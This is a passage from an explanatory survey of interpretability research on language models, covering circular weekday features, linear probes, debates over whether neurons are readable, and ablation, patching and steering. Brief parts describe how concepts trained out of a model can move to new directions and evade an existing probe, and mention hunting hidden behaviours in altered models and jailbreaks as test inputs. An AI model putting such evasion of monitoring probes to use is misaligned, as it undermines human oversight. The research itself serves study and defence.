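A probe for Monday could work perfectly along the first axis, with a threshold of 0.8. But that axis gives Tuesday and Sunday equal scores, so it can't distinguish them. The second axis ranks Wednesday first, then Tuesday, then Thursday, and gives Monday zero. That order would puzzle anyone who didn't know about the circle, but the two scores together identify every day.

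In ordinary text, the reading also depends on the words before the weekday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The points for any one day were typically scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. If the scatter is equal in every direction, this is about 0.46 along one axis, more than the 0.38 gap between Monday and Tuesday. Earlier words caused most of the scatter by moving all seven days together. Subtracting this shared movement reduced the scatter to 0.23.

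Researchers disagree about whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the point for Monday toward Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had about as much effect. When a sentence was uncertain between two days, the point moved toward the centre of the circle instead of around it. The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, at least for days of the week. A direction that points halfway between Monday and Tuesday may therefore not represent anything.

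Directions that represent numbers can be similarly confusing. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B represents sums on several circles, including one that repeats every 10. If 10, 20 and 30 score highest along an axis of that circle, 9, 11, 19 and 21 would score next highest.

It is unclear how many unreadable directions come from features like these. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions by how irreducible they seemed. The groups for days, months and years ranked in the top 30, but the researchers found few others they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or hard to interpret.

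### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can predict the labels, at least on text similar to the test data. It doesn't show that later layers compute that sum. GPT-2 has the weekday circle, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is", and guessing would solve about 7. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that not all of the features marking plural nouns affected the verb.

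A model may solve a problem without using the structure that a probe has found. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle of months from the activations on a word such as "August". But to find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as it would in any other sum, and later layers convert 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered 14. The model may still use the circle at "August" to identify the starting month. This would fit with Engels and colleagues' finding, in two similar models, that moving the starting day or month around its circle changed the answer.

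In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish what a model represents from what it relies on. A model that screens job applications might represent each applicant's gender without using it in its decisions.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. Fel and colleagues trained models to avoid expressing or relying on certain concepts. In some cases the original probe stopped working because the concept had moved to another direction, where a newly trained linear probe could find it. In some image models, methods that removed the information a linear probe could use still left information about the concept in how the activations varied together. A classifier that used squares and products of the activations could recover the concept, although no single direction was enough to detect it.

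## Are neurons readable after all with better methods?

Many neurons in recent language models seem readable, at least when they are strongly active. Four studies from 2026 support this. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, found that small sets of neurons account for particular behaviours. Cammarata, and later Tigges and colleagues, all at Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main job. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream.

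Critics mostly find the work interesting but dispute its implications. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in models being understandable, although Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He also co-authored the later Goodfire study, so the essay and the study are not independent evidence.

### Four claims about neurons

Someone who says that neurons are readable may mean any of four things, and each can be true when the others are false.

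| Claim | How to test it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons matter on each token | Switch off the rest and see whether the predictions change | The remaining neurons may each have several unrelated triggers |
| A neuron has few triggers | Sort the texts that activate it | Its output may mix several concepts |
| A neuron's output has one meaning | Read its output vector | Unrelated texts may activate it, as with "John" |
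| A description predicts the neuron | Predict its activations from the description alone | The description may be a list of unrelated triggers |

Superposition is compatible with the claim that few neurons matter on each token. The earlier made-up neuron for legal text, HTTP requests and Korean is active on only about 0.1% of tokens. In a layer full of such neurons, very few would be active at once, even though all of them would be polysemantic. In the toy models, features can share neurons because the features are rarely active, so superposition also predicts that most neurons are inactive most of the time.

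### Two hundred neurons for one choice

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb. The circuits they built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP's output coordinates. They also wanted to know whether neurons could match sparse autoencoder features.

They judged each circuit by the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. If m is this difference, then

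faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit under study is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if m is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing, 4.8 with only the circuit and 1.2 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Completeness measures how well the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit. If it can do the task well, removing the circuit hardly changes m, even when the circuit can also do the task alone.

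For each of four sentence types, the researchers selected neurons using 300 pairs such as "The parents are" and "The parent is", then tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They first estimated each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients, which gradually moves the neuron's activation from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and adds up the effects on m. With these estimates, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

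A different estimate, RelP, closed the gap. It treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given sentence, so researchers can trace every neuron's effect back through the model in a single pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Part of the neurons' earlier disadvantage therefore came from how researchers had picked them.

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so 200 is less than 0.05% of them. The 200 may include repeats, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.

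However, the circuit only has to account for the choice between "has" and "have". The sentences follow templates, and every neuron outside the circuit stays at its average over similar sentences. Those averages can still contain the information that the text is an English sentence and that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons supply what distinguishes the two words, which is much less than the model needs to produce either one.

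The researchers also got similar results when they selected neurons without using the paired sentences. They then studied a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model can first identify the state as Texas. The researchers found small sets of neurons for steps like this, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

### Switching off weak activations

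Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model they used also has a shared expert that processes every token.

For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average.

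That is a small loss given how many activations were removed, but particular abilities may have declined more than the average. The study also describes restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that reasoning declined more than average.

The percentage also looks better than it is because it leaves out the shared expert. On LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise, which is still a small share but about one and a half times 7.8%.

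The same group repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them "dense" models (without experts). They allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Even the largest dense Gemma needs a much larger share than Goodfire's headline figure suggests.

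The share of neurons left to explain falls by less than half from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number left to explain is far higher.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
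| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind one choice and kept the others at their averages, while inneratom-ai set the others to zero and required the model to keep predicting all kinds of text. But the numbers show that a full account of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear label.

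Some of the increase may come from the test. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute amount and the test is stricter for them. The method also ranks neurons by activation alone, but a neuron's contribution to the stream depends on the length of its output vector too. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 3 adds more than one with an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 1. A ranking that accounted for length might need fewer neurons.

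### Neurons that see only some of the text

Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model can also look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly punctuation, the expert's neurons will activate most strongly on punctuation, regardless of how they would respond to other tokens.

inneratom-ai measured selectivity by whether a neuron's strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective by this measure, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, the researchers then sorted the same tokens with k-means, the clustering algorithm that PRISM also uses. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens.

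This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested. Its routing depends much less on which token it processes, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model. Routing also can't explain Cammarata's main estimate, because that comes from a dense model, where every neuron processes every token.

### The 90% estimate

Cammarata has done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles do a single main job, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things. He puts the share with two related jobs at around 7%, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

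He contrasts this with the 2023 OpenAI project he started, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the same share, reporting that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of 307,000 neurons.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests and different models, so they don't show an improvement on one scale. To capture half of the variance, predictions need a correlation of about 0.7 with the real activations. A neuron could fail that test and still have one main function, for example if it responds to many place names but more strongly to some than a short description would suggest. The newer figure also gives more weight to strong activations. The two figures don't show how GPT-2 XL would do in Cammarata's audit, or how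 Qwen3-32B would do in OpenAI's test.

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also affects the result. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs could be unrelated. Separate counting is reasonable for gated neurons, since each pole adds the output vector with a different sign. But it gives a share of poles, which isn't directly comparable with older shares of neurons.

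Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on how he treats weak activations and on decisions such as whether to count related idioms in two languages as one thing. He examined some sets of neurons more closely, judging them by their strong activations, and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

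He cares more about why things share a neuron. He thinks most remaining cases come from recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things step by step. Judging what counts as "related" is therefore especially important, because an auditor who expects a connection can usually think of one.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Potts objected that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. That criticism was fair for the 90% figure when the essay appeared in October. An independent labelling study would be the best way to check the figure, and inneratom-ai has announced one. The study would be more informative if the raters also saw random directions and didn't know which lists came from neurons.

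### Counting roles instead of topics

In the Goodfire study from November, Tigges and colleagues used a more systematic way to count a neuron's functions. They traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output in many contexts, then grouped the results into "modes". Two texts belong to the same mode if the neuron plays a similar part in the computation, even if the texts are about different subjects.

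They found that most neurons have either one mode or one that affects the model's output far more than the rest. The remaining neurons have a few modes. This may be compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, who found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by grouping descriptions of texts. A neuron that does the same thing in five kinds of text would have five meanings by their count but only one mode.

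Grouping by role is better for explaining how a model works, because it can bring together texts that only look unrelated. But it gives little weight to a mode that has little effect on the output in most text, even if that mode matters a great deal in a rare situation.

One of Goodfire's own examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. It is easy to think of reasons the two might be related, since both words end in "ado" and Colorado has tornadoes, but we can't tell from this whether the model learned the connection for either reason. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

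Their analysis also includes random directions as a baseline, a control that a method like this needs. If random mixtures of neurons had one dominant mode as often as single neurons do, the result would come from how the method groups contexts. The BERT study shows that this is a real risk, since its annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons.

Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more broadly, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions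 in the photographs.

They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a rival hypothesis to test it against. For neurons, at least two comparisons are useful. Comparing them with random directions in the trained model tests whether the neuron axes are special, and comparing them with neurons in an untrained model tests whether training produced the pattern. For example, the trained neurons of Gemma-2-2B scored barely higher than untrained ones on Ye and colleagues' automated metric.

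### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap tried to answer three objections to studying neurons: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, the method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

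On the first objection, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even a neuron that looks polysemantic may rarely do this. The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the same token for the password cracker and for the Gospel.

The test checks only for concepts promoted at once, so a neuron with an unrelated function at each pole would pass. The lens also shows no second concept for a vector that promotes nothing it can read. The 1% figure is therefore good evidence that readable outputs are rarely mixed, but weaker evidence that nearly all outputs have one meaning.

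Understanding a neuron's output also doesn't explain why the neuron became active, which requires explaining its inputs. If interference activates a neuron that pushes the model toward "John", the output has a clear meaning even though the push is unhelpful.

On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with the logit lens's poor results in early and middle layers, because layers can share a set of directions that differs from the one the output matrix uses. A vector for "spider" could then mean the same thing at layers 12 and 20 without directly promoting the token "spider" at either.

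If the result holds widely, researchers won't need a new dictionary for each layer. They could compare the output vectors of neurons in different layers and expect similar vectors to do similar things. The words "roughly" and "most" leave room for exceptions. The experiment also concerns only what neurons write to the residual stream, so it doesn't show that the same kinds of text activate neurons throughout the model.

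The third objection was partly right. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so facts are distributed. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, and the model could reach a fact by several readable routes. Hypothetically, a model might recall who wrote the fourth Gospel through neurons for the Bible or through neurons for famous Johns. If someone blocks one route, the other may still supply the answer.

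A fact can be spread over many neurons even if none of those neurons is polysemantic, that is, even if no single neuron does several unrelated things. Researchers who earlier argued against interpreting single neurons often took evidence that facts are distributed as a reason to expect polysemantic neurons.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

A good description should let someone predict what a neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Other models then used the descriptions in several tests.

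In the first test, a judge model had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. This is a clear success, but random text is an easy comparison. The test would rarely catch a description that confused 2000 with 2001, because few random passages mention either year. Huang and colleagues showed this problem for the older method.

High accuracy also means less when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose only one passage in 1,000 strongly activates the neuron, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. Out of a million passages, it would correctly select 950 and wrongly select about 50,000, so fewer than 2% of its selections would be right. That share would be much higher if nearly all the judge's mistakes were missed activations, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake.

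A second test measured how well a neuron's description could stand in for its real activations. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced its activations, token by token, with values that another model had estimated from the description. Where the neuron is strongly active, these estimates undid 73% of the damage that could be undone in the test.

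That percentage is relative to the most damage that any replacement could undo. If switching off the neuron did 10 units of damage and the best possible replacement could undo 8, a score of 73% would mean that the description undid about 5.8. The test is still better than the 2023 correlation in one respect, because it weights mistakes by how much they affect the model's predictions. It is also more favourable to neurons, because it leaves out the weak activations that are hardest to describe. The result can't be compared directly with the average correlation of 0.12 that Lee and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL.

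In another test, a model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because the description has to capture something that drives the neuron beyond the particular texts in the corpus. But a description can pass by identifying only one effective trigger. For the three-trigger neuron, "Korean text" could easily pass while missing the legal text that causes 90% of its activations.

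The tests support Goodfire's view that strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones and that models depend more on the strong ones. They also show that today's agents can produce much better descriptions than a single prompt with five excerpts. They don't give a share of readable neurons that can be compared with Cammarata's 90%.

### Text outside the usual corpora

All of these numbers depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but argued that explanations matter most in new or unusual situations, because that is where a model may do something nobody expected.

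The post lists several kinds of text that would make good tests:

- patterns invented for the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment, which the model has to learn on the spot
- gibberish and glitch tokens
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in later training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

An average over ordinary text could easily miss a failure on one kind of text. If that kind makes up 1% of the test data and starts with an average loss, its loss could double while the overall average rose by only 1%, well below Goodfire's 2.9%. The same problem applies to the finding that neurons have a few describable modes, because a mode that appears only during jailbreaks may never show up in a sample of web pages.

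testingthewaters also suggests asking whether an explanation tells us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. This is a demanding standard. If someone gives a model a contract and finds that a neuron for legal text is active, they have learned little. They would learn more if the neuron showed that the model took the contract for a forgery. Predicting a neuron's activation from a passage doesn't test this, because it goes from the text to the neuron instead of from the neuron to something the text doesn't reveal.

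*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some evidence that neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors and steering vectors, and used them to look for hidden behaviours in models. Their tests went somewhat beyond ordinary web text by including models deliberately altered through additional training.

### Neurons that recur in different models

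Another way to find meaningful neurons is to check which ones reappear in a separately trained model. If two models learn nearly the same neuron from different starting points, the neuron probably reflects something in the data. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) call these "Rosetta Neurons" and count them in language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

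They ran pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families on the same set of about 10 million tokens. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in the other model whose activations correlated most closely with its own. They counted two neurons as a pair only if each was the other's best match.

The number of Rosetta Neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. It followed a power law

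R = c × Nᵅ

where R is the number of shared neurons, N is the total number, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from around 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. With these exponents, the number of shared neurons grows 7- to 15-fold over that range, while their share falls to between 14% and 31% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no steady trend, so the growth doesn't come simply from having more neurons to compare.

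The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, and more specialised in areas such as code and mathematics. The other neurons, which made up a growing majority, remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues interpret this as a split between clean neurons and neurons in superposition. Their interpretation seems to contradict Goodfire's account.

Their explanation ranks features by importance, with the importance of the feature at rank r proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score, which compares the variation in its best neuron that comes from that feature with the variation that comes from others. Features that score above a threshold are each represented by a neuron that recurs across models. As a model grows, more features pass the threshold, but even more new features are added below it, where features are mixed together.

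This account produces the right kind of curve, but it assumes that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the fit can't show that this is true. The group of unmatched neurons could also grow for other reasons, even if those neurons were readable. For example, one model might have separate neurons for sports cars and vans, while another has neurons for old cars and new ones. All four neurons would be easy to label, but those in one model would match those in the other poorly.

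The matching method may also miss some shared neurons. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is set by chance during training, so its counterpart in another model could have the opposite sign. The two neurons would then have a strongly negative correlation, and a search for the highest correlation would miss the match. This could affect comparisons with Qwen-2.5, which has gated neurons.

The study doesn't refute the 90% estimate, but it gives a reason to be careful about examples. Researchers are most likely to notice neurons that are selective and appear in many models. A sample of these neurons could seem very readable while the larger, less selective group remained mostly unexamined. Only a random sample judged by a fixed standard would show how readable that group is.

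### How much of the model a label explains

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. This figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of understanding. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, since someone could label nearly every neuron in a model and still be unable to explain most of what the model does with them.

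The largest Gemma 3 model can need 286,000 neurons for a single token. With a complete set of labels, we would know what each neuron usually responds to and what it tends to promote, but not why this combination leads to one answer or which small change in the prompt would lead to another. To find that out, researchers have to follow the connections between neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for verbs, and then do the same for much less tidy behaviour.

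Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. His view seems reasonable if the hard part was always understanding the whole computation. It is less convincing when applied to the choice of tools. Many researchers trained sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to use, and the 2026 results have considerably weakened that reason.

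Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far and that he wasn't offering a full solution. He also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The "social security" neurons described earlier suggest that combinations sometimes matter a lot, because even a correct list of what triggers each neuron wouldn't show that their sum is a clean signal for the phrase.

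## What happens when a single neuron or direction is changed?

Top-activating examples and trained probes show that an activation correlates with some property of the text, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activation while the model runs and see how the output changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation, activation patching and steering each add some multiple of a direction *u* of length one to an activation vector *h*, so the part of *h* at right angles to *u* stays the same. Ablation replaces the reading along *u* with a fixed value, either zero or the reading's average over many texts. Activation patching replaces it with the reading from another input. Steering adds a chosen amount to it.

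In the earlier toy model, the stream (2, −1, 2) had a reading of 2.8 along (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose the average reading is m = 0.5, the reading on a second input is p = 4, and the steering strength is s = 5.

| Intervention | New vector | New reading | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h − (u · h) u | 0 | Does the model need anything along *u*? |
| Mean ablation | h + (m − u · h) u | 0.5 | Does it need the reading to vary from text to text? |
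| Patching | h + (p − u · h) u | 4 | Does *u* carry the difference between two inputs? |
| Steering | h + s u | 7.8 | What can a push along *u* make the model do? |

For a neuron, *u* is a coordinate axis, so the intervention changes a single number. Researchers also patch whole components. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of storing an MLP layer's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the layer matters for recalling where landmarks are.

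The choice between zero and the mean can affect the result. If a neuron's activation is always close to 3, later layers have adapted to that value, so setting it to zero may do damage even though the neuron carries almost no information. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but it doesn't always do less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) that it hurt an image classifier's performance more than zero ablation did, possibly because many ReLU neurons are at zero for most images, so their mean is a value they rarely take.

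### Why removing one neuron often changes little

Suppose three neurons each raise the logit of "Paris" by 2 relative to "Rome", and nothing else favours either word. The gap is 6, so the model gives "Paris" a 99.8% chance against "Rome". Removing one neuron lowers this to 98.2%, while removing all three lowers it to 50%. A researcher who removed each neuron separately might conclude that none of them matters.

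Later layers can hide the effect further. Suppose one of the neurons adds 2 to the gap, and a normally inactive component adds 1.5 whenever that neuron is missing. Removing the neuron then reduces the gap by only 0.5. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues that found this kind of backup behaviour in large language models. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the neuron does nothing.

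Earlier results are consistent with this. Zeroing the French neuron had far less effect in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and Tigges and colleagues could remove most of the weak activations with little effect. Removing neurons in groups would reveal redundancy, but there are too many groups to try. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion even if we count only pairs.

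### Selective units in image classifiers

An early use of ablation cast doubt on the practice of studying readable neurons at all. Morcos and colleagues worked with three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They ablated single units, meaning neurons or, in the two larger networks, whole feature maps (one detector applied across the image). They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

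selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and b is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6, and one that is active only for cats scores 1.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks forced to memorise random labels were more sensitive to losing units than networks that learned real labels, so heavy dependence on single units may be a sign that a network has memorised its data. They warned that methods built around highly selective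 units could be misleading.

But a unit can be readable without being selective for one class. A unit that detects fur would be easy to read but would score low on class selectivity, because cats, dogs and bears all have fur. The researchers noted that they had not measured selectivity for such features. The test also averages the damage over all images. A unit active for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes affects about 0.1% of the images, so removing it could ruin the results for all of them and barely change the average. The study is good evidence that a tidy list doesn't imply a large overall effect, but it doesn't show that readable neurons are unimportant for the things they detect.

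### Patching through an unused pathway

A successful patch seems to be better evidence than a readable list, because it changes the output in the expected way. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can still be misleading. The problem arises when a direction is a mixture of two others:

- a disconnected direction, whose reading differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the rest of the model
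- a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same reading on both inputs.

Patching the disconnected part or the dormant part alone does nothing. The disconnected part differs between the inputs, though, so patching a mixture of the two adds some of that difference along the dormant part.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

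| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). Its reading is 0.71 when the input is 1 and 3.54 when the input is 5, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction, which raises each of the first two units by 2. The output changes exactly as if the patch had replaced the third unit, although the second unit is always zero when the network runs normally.

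MLP layers have many disconnected directions. A layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space don't affect its output.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model has to complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

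The researchers used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
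|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 124% |
| Direction from the search | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that affects the next step | 14% | 128% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 14% |

Removing the direction's disconnected part barely changes its effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of its effect in the MLP. Patching the entire MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The search could still find an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They found the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL, where a patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

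In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network partly supports the objection about the definition. Because it has no nonlinearity, its axes are not special, and one can rotate them so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes the ordinary pathway and the third unit becomes part of a mixture. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. That distinction is reasonable if one wants to know which component produces the effect. They also tested the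 trained directions on sentences with new names and templates, which makes simple overfitting an unlikely explanation. Whatever one calls the result, a successful patch along an MLP direction needs a second test with the disconnected part removed.

### Why steering disturbs other features

Steering adds *s* times *u* to the activation vector. The new reading along any feature direction *f* is

(h + s u) · f = h · f + s (u · f)

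so every feature's reading shifts by s times u · f. Only features exactly perpendicular to *u* are unaffected.

In the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, two feature directions have a dot product of 0.31 if they are neighbours and −0.81 otherwise. Steering along feature 1 with a strength of 2 therefore raises the readings of features 2 and 5 by 0.62 and lowers those of features 3 and 4 by 1.62. If feature 3 was active with a strength of 1, its reading falls to −0.62 and the ReLU sets it to zero, so an edit meant only to add feature 1 also erases feature 3.

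In a larger space, each overlap is smaller, but there are far more of them. With 50 active features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the stream vector has a length of about 7. A push of the same length shifts the reading of a typical unrelated feature by 0.11. But with 34 million features in random directions, the most affected one shifts by about 0.6. Ordinary interference varies from token to token as different features become active, whereas steering shifts the same features in the same way at every token.

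### Interference between unrelated features

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such overlaps matter in trained models. They grouped sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small by the meaning of their automated descriptions. For each target feature, they steered along features from other groups and measured whether the model's predictions moved toward the target's tokens. The shift was larger when the two features' directions had a higher cosine, even after the researchers accounted for similarity of meaning. This matches the formula's prediction, though the effect was much weaker in GPT-2 small.

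Overlap doesn't explain all of their results. They also calculated a second kind of steering vector from gradients for a feature's top tokens, and it had about ten times the effect. The effect of these vectors hardly depended on the cosine, and vectors for the target feature itself worked less well than vectors for unrelated features.

They then looked for the same interference in larger models. They put short pieces of text that activate the interfering features in front of a prompt, and counted how often tokens of the target type reached the model's top 30 predictions. The interfering features came from the two small models. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the results were:

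| Target tokens | Random text | Text for interfering features | Text for the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 24.5% | 28.2% | 37.2% |
| Numbers | 7.1% | 8.9% | 25.6% |
| Science | 42.2% | 48.2% | 67.3% |

The interference seems to transfer, but the gains over random text are small and uneven. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct showed no clear gain for science, and several other types of feature transferred poorly. In Pythia-70M, one of the models the features came from, the interfering text did worse than random text for science (23.1% against 28.6%).

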